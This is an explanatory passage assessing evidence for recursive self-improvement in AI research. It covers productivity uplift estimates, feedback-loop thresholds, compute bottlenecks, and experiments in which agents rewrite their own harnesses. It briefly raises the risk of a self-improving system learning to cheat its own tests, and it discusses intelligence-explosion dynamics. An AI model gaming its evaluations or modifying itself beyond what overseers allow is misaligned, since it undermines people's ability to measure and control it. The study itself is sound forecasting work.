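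Doubling an agent's success rate does not double a researcher's speed. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person has to redo any failure from scratch. With a 23% success rate, the person spends an average of 2.8 hours per task, so delegation hardly helps. With a 46% success rate, the average falls to 2.1 hours, making the person about 1.4 times as fast as without the agent. The benefit would be larger if failed attempts were partly usable or if the person could check them more quickly.

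### From faster tasks to faster progress

The implications of a fourfold uplift depend on what has quadrupled. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes several meanings. The most demanding is *serial labour acceleration*. A fourfold serial acceleration would mean that AI helps a company as much as if its employees had no AI but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Having four times as many employees would help less. Doing last week's tasks four times as fast may be a smaller gain still, because staff chose those tasks knowing that they had AI.

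If a researcher spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 on other work, and AI makes the coding four times as fast, the same work takes 25 hours instead of 40. If the researcher fills the 15 saved hours with the same mix of work, output rises 1.6-fold.

Suppose the researcher instead spends those 15 hours on dashboards that would have taken 60 hours to code by hand. The week's work would have taken 100 hours without AI, so the researcher can truthfully report working 2.5 times as fast. But if the dashboards are worth only a tenth as much as ordinary work that takes the same time by hand, the value of the week's output has risen by 15%.

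Kwa estimates researchers' uplift from how much code Anthropic produces, rather than from the researchers' own impressions. In the simplest version, a researcher's output is the amount of code multiplied by the amount of other work, each raised to the power of its original share of working time. If coding took half the time and the amount of other work stayed the same, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

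This calculation assumes a particular answer to how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. A more general version describes this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which is higher when code is a better substitute. If coding originally took half of the time, then

U = (½g^(σ−1) + ½)^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Here U is the researcher's uplift, g is how much AI speeds up an hour of coding, and M is the growth in code output, which is 8. When σ = 1, the general version reduces to the simple one.

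| σ | Speedup of each hour of coding | Time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91-fold |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding as they get faster at it, so only an enormous speedup could explain eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, so a smaller speedup is enough. The effects cancel almost exactly when code output grows by a factor close to e², or about 7.4.

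The estimate depends much more on how researchers spent their time before AI. Kwa assumes coding took half their time, but acknowledges substantial uncertainty. If coding took 30%, the simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9.

The calculation also treats every line of code as equally valuable. If AI helps more with low-stakes code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same functionality, a rough figure from METR's 2025 trial, the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa also assumes that researchers use their time well, but the researcher building dashboards does not. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any help that AI gives with work other than coding. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

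Redwood Research's guess for Mythos Preview is lower, about 1.55. The difference in timing explains little of the gap, since Kwa's simple formula would still give 2.4 for the 5.8-fold code output of early 2026. The main disagreement is about how much of the extra code was useful.

Even a genuine fourfold uplift in labour would not make research four times as fast, because experiments need chips. If staff work four times as fast with the same hardware, they have only a quarter as much computation for each idea. Redwood Research estimates the speed of research as

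research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With four times the labour and no extra compute, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. AI progress speeds up less, because some of it comes from using more compute in training runs. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger runs. If only algorithmic progress accelerates, the overall speedup is ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75.

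| Labour uplift | Speed of research | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55-fold (Redwood Research's guess) | 1.27-fold | 1.18-fold |
| 2.5-fold (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.66-fold | 1.44-fold |
| 4-fold (Anthropic's survey, taken literally) | 2.15-fold | 1.75-fold |
| 5.3-fold | 2.5-fold | 2-fold |

The constants are uncertain. Redwood Research considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Across that range, a fourfold labour uplift speeds up progress 1.3-fold to 2.1-fold, and doubling the pace of progress takes a 3.7-fold to 21-fold uplift. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take about ten times the uplift it had observed, which Redwood Research disputes. If the observed uplift was fourfold, doubling would take a fortyfold uplift, which implies a labour exponent of about 0.25, below that range.

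The labour uplift needed to double the pace of progress also depends on how much of that progress comes from algorithms rather than larger runs. Kaplan disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models used little training compute, which suggests that algorithms may account for more than two-thirds of Anthropic's progress. If they account for nine-tenths, a fourfold labour uplift is enough to double the pace. That would make it easier to reconcile the surveys with METR's October suggestion that AI might be about doubling the pace at Anthropic, but a fourfold uplift is still more than Kwa or Redwood Research estimated earlier in the year.

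More chips would also speed up research. Kwa considers a case in which labour uplift reaches 3.5-fold while a company's compute grows eightfold over two years. With Redwood Research's exponents, research then goes about 5.1 times as fast, but AI assistance accounts for only a factor of two and the additional chips for a factor of about 2.5.

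## Whether one cycle strengthens the next

Suppose a company gains 8 points on the ECI in a six-month development cycle, then 6 points in three months, then 4.5 points in six weeks. Its progress speeds up from 1.3 points a month to 2 and then 3. But each gain is three-quarters of the one before, so if the pattern continues, the total approaches but never exceeds 32 points. A second company takes six months for every cycle, but each gain is a fifth larger than the last.

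| Cycle | First company: gain | Points a month | Total | Second company: gain | Points a month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.3 | 8 | 8 | 1.3 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 14 | 9.6 | 1.6 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 18.5 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 29.1 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 21.9 | 13.8 | 2.3 | 42.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 24.4 | 16.6 | 2.8 | 59.5 |

The first company finishes all five cycles within a year and is well ahead at that point. The second passes 32 points after about 19 months and keeps gaining. The first company's acceleration also depends entirely on its cycles getting shorter. If cycles can't be shorter than six weeks, its next two gains take six weeks each, and its speed falls from 3 points a month to 2.3 and then 1.7.

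Recursion requires each improvement to help produce the next. Schmid's 2026 essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with AI agents. An agent that retries a failed task improves its output, and one that saves a new tool for later tasks improves itself, but the process is recursive only if the agent also gets better at finding further improvements. Schmid adds a stricter requirement, that the system must make its own tests harder without learning to cheat them, and thinks no public system does this yet.

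The second company's growing gains might still come from a growing budget. To rule that out, an observer needs to know whether the gains would still grow if staff and chips stayed constant.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues say that acceleration is self-sustaining only if a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. If that rate rose by exactly 1%, efficiency would only keep growing by the same percentage each period.

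Higher efficiency affects later improvements in two ways. The direct effect is that past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. Let d be the percentage change in the rate of improvement when efficiency rises by 1% and research effort stays the same. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, d is well below one, because ideas become harder to find.

The other effect runs through AI. A 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by k percent, each 1% rise in capability raises research effort by e percent, and each 1% rise in effort raises the rate of improvement by r percent. These responses multiply, so growth speeds up if

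d + r × e × k > 1

If d is below one, subtracting it from both sides and dividing by 1 − d gives

[r / (1 − d)] × e × k > 1

The left-hand side is the *loop strength*. Its first factor, r / (1 − d), is the *return to research*, which is how many percent efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. If r and d are both 0.5, the return is one. A 1% gain in efficiency then supplies half of the extra improvement needed to keep efficiency growing at the same rate, and AI has to supply the other half by raising research effort by 1%.

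The two hypothetical companies that automated their research to different degrees also had a return of one, since each doubling of efficiency took twice as much research as the last. At the fully automated company, each doubling made AI 1.5 times as productive, a loop strength of about 0.58. At the company where people still chose the experiments, each doubling made the team 2.5 times as productive, a loop strength of about 1.32.

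### Estimating the three factors

The return to research can be estimated from two growth rates. If research effort grows at rate g_R and efficiency at rate g_A, the growth rate of efficiency itself changes in proportion to r × g_R − (1 − d) × g_A. When efficiency grows steadily, this expression is zero, and rearranging it gives

return to research = g_A / g_R

Research effort combines staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending, because a company that spends efficiently will spend more on inputs that contribute more. The method assumes steady growth, so it becomes less reliable if recursive self-improvement has already begun to change the pace of growth.

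The response of capability to efficiency, k, comes from the relationship between training compute and ECI scores. The estimated slope is 6.5, so doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling efficiency does the same, because both double effective compute. The other term, e, is then the proportional rise in research effort per ECI point. The index's arbitrary units do not affect the loop strength, because larger units would lower k and raise e by the same factor.

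The response of research effort to capability, e, is the hardest to estimate. A company could measure it by giving comparable teams different generations of a model and comparing how much research they complete, but no published study has done this at a leading company. Uplift surveys compare working with AI to working without it, so they don't directly measure how much one more ECI point adds.

Another method is to infer e from spending. If s is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, then

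e = γ × s

γ describes how well a more capable AI substitutes for more copies of the old one. Cunningham and colleagues have no data on s, but they derive a range of 0.15 to 0.3 for γ from older research. In that range, one ECI point is worth about as much as running 16% to 35% more copies.

### The calibration and what it depends on

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both grow threefold a year, so the return to research is one. With k at 6.5, the loop strength exceeds one if e is above 1/6.5, which means each ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

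They compare this threshold with progress since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its first coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold uplift. That is a gain of about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of about 0.56, well below one. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a nearly twelvefold uplift.

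The result is sensitive to the inputs. The table recalculates the loop strength under other assumptions, with k always at 6.5.

| Assumptions | Effort gain needed per ECI point | Estimated gain per point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' calibration | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| The fourfold uplift applies only to labour, as in Redwood Research's formula | 15% | 5% | 0.31 |
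| The same, with Kwa's central uplift of 2.5-fold | 15% | 3% | 0.2 |
| Efficiency grows sixfold a year | 9% | 9% | 0.92 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold, and the uplift applies only to labour | 7% | 5% | 0.65 |
| Research effort grows tenfold a year | 32% | 9% | 0.27 |

The conclusion that the loop is too weak depends heavily on the threefold growth of efficiency, which comes from the 2024 study of models up to 2023. With Ho's more recent best guess of tenfold, the condition would be met if a fourfold uplift meant four times as much research. It probably means less, because staff may have exaggerated the uplift and labour is only one input to research. These two corrections are a better reason than the original calculation to think the loop was below the threshold.

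Data on training compute since 2024 would help show how fast efficiency has grown. If k is 6.5, threefold growth in efficiency adds only about 7 ECI points a year, half the observed 14, and growth in training compute would have to account for the rest. If the compute used to train leading models hardly grew, efficiency must have grown almost ninefold a year. Kaplan's disclosure about the 2026 Claude models makes the higher rate more plausible but gives no growth rate for compute.

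Research effort may also have grown much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less. If AI systems that do research account for a tenth of research spending and their compute grows 100-fold in a year, while staff and experimental compute grow threefold, research effort grows about 4.3-fold. The gain needed per ECI point then rises from 15% to 20%.

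The 9% is also an average over two years, and later points may have raised uplift more than earlier ones. Suppose uplift rose from nothing to 1.5-fold over the first ten points and to fourfold over the last six. The average would still be 9% per point, but each of the last six would have raised uplift by about 18%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. However, the 9% may be too high, because Anthropic's survey asked about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview is four points above Opus 4.8, the average falls to 7%.

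The spending method gives a stricter result. With γ at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers for e to reach 0.15. With γ at 0.15, spending the whole budget this way would still leave e just below 0.15. But the estimates behind γ come from two studies of older models on different tasks, so this is weak evidence that the threshold is far away.

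Finally, better methods may not replace more chips indefinitely. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute times the smaller of efficiency and training compute. With compute fixed at 10 units, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 20 adds nothing. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that many gains depend on scale is some evidence for such a limit. However, researchers may have found methods that depend on scale because companies kept buying more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, people or AI systems would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed scale.

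In a note accompanying the paper, two METR co-authors describe its calibration as a very loose first draft. They are least certain about how capability affects algorithmic progress, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Crossing the threshold before progress visibly accelerates

Burtsev independently derives a similar threshold, the point at which R exceeds one in his model of delayed feedback. R, his criticality number, has three parts:

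R = χ × a / σ

Here, a is how much a gain in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if none of the benefit were lost. χ is the fraction of that benefit that remains after review, testing, training and deployment, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose a gain would raise productivity by 3%, but half of that benefit is lost and further progress becomes 1% harder. R is then 3 × 0.5 / 1 = 1.5. A company could raise R by checking AI-written research more efficiently, even if its models stayed the same.

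The formula does not include the number of staff or chips. In Burtsev's model, more staff and chips speed up research without changing whether one gain leads to a larger one. A company with a huge budget can therefore progress faster than a smaller company, even if its R is below one and the smaller company's is above one.

Just above the threshold, the effect is too small to see. For values of R close to one, an extra gain grows at a rate of about

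h × (R − 1) / (1 + h × R × τ)

where h is how quickly progress becomes harder in a year, and τ is the feedback delay. If h is 0.5, the delay is six months and R is 1.1, the extra gain grows by about 4% a year and takes 18 years to double. If R is 0.9, it shrinks by about 4% a year. On a chart of capability scores, the two companies would look almost the same for several years, although only one has crossed the threshold. If R then rose to 2, an extra gain would double in about two years.

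Burtsev is therefore right that, in this model, the threshold comes before any visible bend in the curve. The amount of warning an observer would get from measuring R directly depends on how quickly R rises, and Burtsev has no empirical estimates of a, χ or σ.

Burtsev's simulations also show that feedback can matter a great deal below the threshold. They use a capability scale from 0 (today) to 1 (the limit of current research methods), and for illustration they place artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years, a figure he took roughly from expert surveys. The highest values of R in the table follow from his formula.

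| Potential feedback (a) | Highest R | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the values of a to produce different kinds of behaviour, so these times are not forecasts. In the second row, the interval between AGI and ASI shrinks by 19 years even though R never comes close to one. In the third row, R exceeds one only briefly, and the interval shrinks by 60 years. In every row with feedback, R eventually falls, because the difficulty of progress grows without bound as capability approaches its limit of 1. A new research method could raise that limit and start another period of acceleration.

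Measuring a single company might also miss the loop. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from each other's. Together they have an R of 1.1, so published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs can produce an acceleration that neither company could sustain alone.

### Growth spurts

The loop strength can exceed one for a while and then fall. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model development than with others, and think this is likely to produce growth spurts.

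Suppose training a model takes 100 units of compute. Of these, 90 go to a process that AI can make more efficient, and 10 go to another necessary process that AI can't improve. AI halves the compute the first process needs in six months, and each later halving takes a third less time than the one before.

| Halvings of the first process | Months for the latest halving | Total compute needed | Growth in overall efficiency per month |
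|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | – |
| 1 | 6 | 55 | 10% |
| 2 | 4 | 32.5 | 14% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 21.3 | 17% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 15.6 | 19% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 12.8 | 18% |
| 6 | 0.8 | 11.4 | 16% |

For more than 14 months, growth in overall efficiency speeds up, as it would in a self-sustaining acceleration. It then slows, because the process that AI cannot improve takes up most of the remaining compute. The total never falls below 10 units, however good AI becomes at its part of the work. The example's assumptions are optimistic, because slower overall progress would probably also make the later halvings take longer.

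A spurt can also end because the process being improved reaches its limit. If chips run at half their maximum speed, better software can at most double their speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models cheaper to run, and less with designing new kinds of model. If companies reported which types of improvement their AI systems had made, outsiders could better judge whether an acceleration was likely to last.

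Making models run on less compute creates another feedback loop, because the same chips can then run more AI researchers, which may find further improvements. In principle, this could push a company over the threshold even if the main loop is too weak to do so alone. METR's NanoGPT results suggest that this second loop was still weak in mid-2026, since running more copies of an agent helps little if they all stop finding improvements at the same point.

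### Experiments with repeated self-modification

Leading companies can't cheaply repeat a whole development cycle to see whether it has become more productive. Researchers instead study small loops in which an AI agent edits its own *harness*, the code that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory. The model usually stays the same.

An unchanged improver can find one improvement after another, so a rising score in such a loop does not establish recursion. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends comparing improvement procedures from the same starting point and with the same resources. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) adds that the agent with the best score may not produce the best successors.

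The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which writes modified versions of itself. The system tests these versions on programming tasks and keeps an archive of them to build on. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its score rose from 14% to 38% on the tasks used for selection, and from 14% to 31% on the full benchmark. In a control experiment reported in the original paper, *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), the first agent wrote all the new versions, and the system could not keep improving. The modified agents therefore seem to have been better at improving agents, as well as at programming.

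One cycle may not strengthen the next in work other than programming. The Darwin Gödel Machine improves itself by rewriting its own code, so becoming a better programmer also makes it better at improving itself. An agent that gets better at reviewing papers has no such advantage. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a version, DGM-Hyperagents, that can also rewrite the procedure it uses to make changes. After developing it on paper reviewing and robotics, they tested it on grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems.

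To measure the system's ability to improve other agents, the researchers froze its improvement procedure, gave it 50 attempts, and recorded the gain of the best new agent. The median gain was zero with the original procedure and 63 percentage points with the evolved one. Pairing the evolved procedure with the original grading agent gave 62 points, while pairing the original procedure with the evolved grading agent gave 10. This is strong evidence that the system had become better at improving agents. However, the original grading agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain may have come from fixing a simple fault.

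The evidence that such gains compound is much weaker. When Zhang and colleagues let the systems keep modifying themselves for 200 rounds, the one with prior experience reached 64% and the one starting from scratch reached 61%, but the difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) tested a similar loop on AI research tasks. In eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent and accepted seven, raising the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749. The gains carried over to four other benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting. But Weco's agent proposed the rewrites throughout the run, so the results do not show that the new agent was any better at finding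 further improvements.

Srikanth and colleagues tested that separately, in what they call an *ignition test*. They gave a self-improved agent from midway through the run and Weco's agent the same starting code and 50 rounds each to improve it. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The self-improved agent reached its final range after about 20 rounds, while Weco's agent took about 40. The researchers consider the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs.

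Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, found a clearer difference. Their system can change a model's training data, harness and weights, and it revises its own method after each round. With the same model and budget, the revised method added 7.2 points in the second round, compared with 4.9 for the original. Over five rounds, the revised method added 26.2 points and the original 20.7. Gains shrank each round with both methods, falling below about 1.5 points in the fourth round with the original and in the fifth with the revised one. The system had become better at improving the model, but not by enough to offset the growing difficulty of making further gains. Some of the decline may have occurred because the tests left little room for improvement, since the model already scored 84% on one of them after a single round in the main experiment.

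Changing the model as well as its harness has produced at least one steadier sequence. In *RSI-Env* (2026), an agent raised its score on a test of factual questions from 82% to 85% by editing its harness. The updated agent then wrote 48 training examples and trained the model on them, raising the score to 88%. Two equal gains are too few to establish a trend, and gains on the target test sometimes came with losses elsewhere. The study also found that using a stronger AI as the improver did not consistently give better results.

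The quality of the underlying model can determine whether a loop works. *Dalek* (2026) describes an earlier system, STOP, in which a program for improving other programs was applied to its own code. Its average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. *Dalek* also cites a study in which automatically improving a harness did not consistently work better than using the same computation for more attempts at the task.

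*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker et al., 2026) compared models as improvers by having each one edit another agent's harness. It measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the edits closed on hidden test cases. In 111 runs with five recent models and four kinds of task, Claude Opus 5 did best overall, but it closed anywhere from 18% to 63% of the gap, depending on the task and its own harness.

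Ursekar and colleagues also tested successive releases on one task, answering questions about office documents. Across five GPT releases, the share of the gap closed rose steadily from 3% to 49%. Across five Claude Opus releases, it ranged from 37% to 59%, and some later models did worse than earlier ones. Newer models can therefore be much better at improving agents, which is the kind of response e is meant to measure. But companies built those models with more staff and chips as well as AI assistance, and the benchmark does not use the improved agents to build the next model.

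## Why the indicators may move together or apart

If AI speeds up research, some indicators may not improve, and others may get worse. Suppose a capability index gains 6.5 points for each unit of growth in the natural logarithm of effective compute, the slope estimated earlier for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The yearly gain is then

points per year = 6.5 × (ln a + ln c)

where efficiency grows by a factor of a in a year and training compute by a factor of c. If efficiency grows threefold and compute 4.5-fold, the index gains 16.9 points a year, somewhat more than the 14 that Epoch AI has observed. Now suppose AI doubles the rate of efficiency gains, so that efficiency triples every six months and grows ninefold in a year.

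| Scenario | Efficiency growth | Growth in training compute | Points per year | Compute needed to match last year's best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress without AI's help | 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 16.9 | 33% |
| AI doubles the rate of efficiency gains | 9-fold | 4.5-fold | 24.1 | 11% |
| The same, with training compute frozen | 9-fold | None | 14.3 | 11% |
| No help from AI, but much more spending | 3-fold | 13.5-fold | 24.1 | 33% |

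With AI's help and growing compute, progress is 1.4 times as fast, but each year's best model still takes 4.5 times as much hardware as the last. With compute frozen, progress is slower than it was without AI, even though AI has doubled the rate of efficiency gains. A company without AI's help can also reach 24.1 points a year by buying three times as many chips, and only the last column would distinguish it from the company with AI's help.

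Frozen compute is an extreme case, but compute growth could slow for reasons unrelated to research. Cunningham and colleagues mention shortages of power and capital, and cite a report that local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The gain per model also depends on how often the company produces one. A company that improves by 16.9 points a year and produces a model every six months gains 8.5 points per model. If AI raises the pace to 24.1 points a year and the company moves to three-month cycles, each model gains only 6.0 points. Keeping the gain at 8.5 points would require twice the original pace, and therefore about 40-fold efficiency growth a year if compute still grew 4.5-fold.

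The simplest picture of recursive self-improvement, in which each new model needs less hardware, takes less time and brings a larger gain, therefore requires very rapid efficiency growth. In this example, if a company halved its cycle without using more compute for each new model, efficiency would have to grow more than 180-fold a year for the gain per model to increase. AI could be speeding up research a great deal without producing that pattern.

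### Reinvested savings

When a company's methods improve, it can make the same model more cheaply or a better model for the same money. On this index, one more point always takes about 17% more effective compute. If matching the company's best model costs $100 million, the next point costs another $17 million. If efficiency doubles, matching that model costs $50 million and the next point costs $8.5 million. Customers will still pay as much for a better model, so the company has a reason to aim for a higher score than it would have before.

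Competition adds to the pressure to use more compute. A company whose efficiency grows ninefold a year could keep its old pace of 16.9 points while increasing compute by only 50% each year. But a rival with the same methods and 4.5-fold growth in compute would improve by seven points more in a year. The company is therefore likely to use much of the compute it saves to train a larger model, so better methods may increase the compute used for its newest model.

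A company can also use the weeks that AI saves to improve a model further instead of releasing it sooner. Each model then improves more on the last while the development cycle stays the same length, so an observer who tracks only cycle length can miss the larger gains.

### Research limited by experiments

AI may do much more research without a similar rise in the pace of progress, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. How much this limits progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily extra labour can make up for a lack of experimental compute. The table shows how much research output would rise if labour grew while experimental compute stayed fixed, assuming both inputs have equal weight at the start.

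| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6-fold | 35-fold | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 1.98-fold | 2-fold |
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |

If σ is below one, labour and compute are *complements*, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. If it is above one, they are *substitutes*. There are plausible arguments for both. More researchers could design experiments more carefully and run only the most promising ones. But even a very good researcher eventually has to test ideas at a realistic scale, which requires chips.

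Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for a *software-only* intelligence explosion, in which algorithms improve explosively while the supply of chips stays fixed. They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and that better algorithms let a company run more copies of it. As in the previous section, d describes how much past discoveries help or hinder new ones, and r how much the rate of improvement responds to research effort. The conditions for an explosion are:

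- if σ is above one, d + r > 1
- if σ is exactly one, d + r × (labour's weight in research) > 1
- if σ is below one, d > 1

Suppose d and r are both 0.6 and labour's weight is one half. If labour and compute are substitutes, an explosion happens because d + r is 1.2, which is above one. If σ is one, labour's weight reduces the sum to 0.9, so no explosion happens. An explosion also doesn't happen if labour and compute are complements. Whitfill and Wu consider a d above one fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

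One estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages in this period, and the estimate is based on how far the companies shifted from staff towards research compute. The result was 2.58, which means that labour and compute are easy to substitute for each other.

They then assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's best model. This version depends on the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute for a leading training run. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

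The two versions gave opposite answers from the same spending data because they priced computation differently. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computation. One version used the price of a single operation, which had fallen, so companies seemed to be replacing staff with cheaper computation. The other used the price of a near-frontier experiment, which had risen even relative to wages because models had grown so fast. By that measure, the share grew even as the price rose, so companies probably couldn't do without computation.

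The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Epoch AI instead estimates that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year, although the two figures may define training differently. The error would matter little if the true ratio was constant, but a ratio that changed over the decade could bias both estimates.

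The answer could also change as AI improves. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment at a thousandth of full scale, the same chips support a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu assume this advantage stays constant, but AI systems might become better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests. Compute would then limit research less, even without new chips.

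Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could directly measure how well labour and compute substitute for each other by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. This would be expensive, so they also propose using AI labour instead of human labour in the trial. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling only the researchers helped very little, a rise in the share of research done by AI would be of little help in predicting the future pace of progress.

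Work that only people can do may create another bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two effects of better AI technology. Each chip supplies more AI research labour, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. The paper's model treats tasks as complements, so extra output on one task can't fully replace missing work on another. If a company makes its AI researchers ten times cheaper to run but they still can't choose experiments, its efficiency figures could improve much more than its research output.

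### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI can improve AI with only the capabilities that help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these *narrow* capabilities, as opposed to the *broad* capabilities that raise economic output. They expect self-sustaining acceleration to appear first in narrow capabilities, because computers can check answers most easily in fields such as software and mathematics. Progress in less self-contained work might remain slow.

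Suppose training compute is fixed and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold in one year and ninefold in the next. An index of narrow capabilities gains 6.5 points per unit of natural log efficiency in both years, so its yearly gain doubles from 7.1 to 14.3 points. An index of broad capabilities gains the same 6.5 points per unit in the first year but only 2.6 in the second, because the developers lack suitable training data. Its yearly gain falls from 7.1 to 5.7 points, so progress in most other work slows even though progress on algorithms has accelerated.

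Benchmark scores and business productivity can diverge widely. In a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years, while benchmark scores rose enormously. Business productivity is therefore a poor guide to what is happening inside AI companies. The survey does not establish that broad capabilities were stagnant, because many firms may have been slow to use what the models could already do.

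The gap may also close suddenly. An AI system that is good only at optimising algorithms might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while people use them. Either discovery could turn narrow progress into broad progress. An index that mixes both kinds of capability would then show an acceleration that had started earlier in the narrow tests.

### Delays

Indicators that all respond to the same improvement may do so at different times. Suppose a company gives its researchers a much better model in January. The share of research done by AI rises within weeks, and in March it is still the only indicator that has moved. The researchers find more efficient methods by spring, but the first large model to use them finishes training in autumn. Capability jumps then, while AI's share of research may be flat, so an observer comparing the two could conclude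 that they are unrelated. Revenue from the new model grows the following year and pays for a data centre that opens a year or two later.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes three feedback loops in which AI improves software, chip design, and chip production, each with a longer delay than the last. Forethought argues that the slower loops could still drive an explosion if the software loop is too weak to do so alone. In that case, gains in algorithmic efficiency might shrink for years before the effects of better and more plentiful chips appeared.

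The delay also limits how extreme the growth can be. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that capability can't approach infinity in finite time unless the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. But growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. So if development cycles stop getting shorter, that is good evidence against the most extreme scenario, but growth could still accelerate.

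### Why the indicators might move together

Better research can reduce the compute needed for a given capability, raise the scores of the newest models, and make those models more useful to researchers. But the better research may come from people rather than AI. Developers introduced the first reasoning models in 2024, before AI wrote much of the code at leading companies. Capabilities then grew faster and research agents became more useful, so several indicators rose together after a human invention.

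The indicators should therefore not count as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose each of four indicators has a 20% chance of speeding up in a given year without recursive self-improvement. If they were independent, all four would speed up in the same year only 0.16% of the time. If a single human invention can move all four, the chance could be close to 20%.

The revenue loop connects the indicators as well. Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition for self-sustaining acceleration to include it. Leaving out data, the sum of three terms must exceed one:

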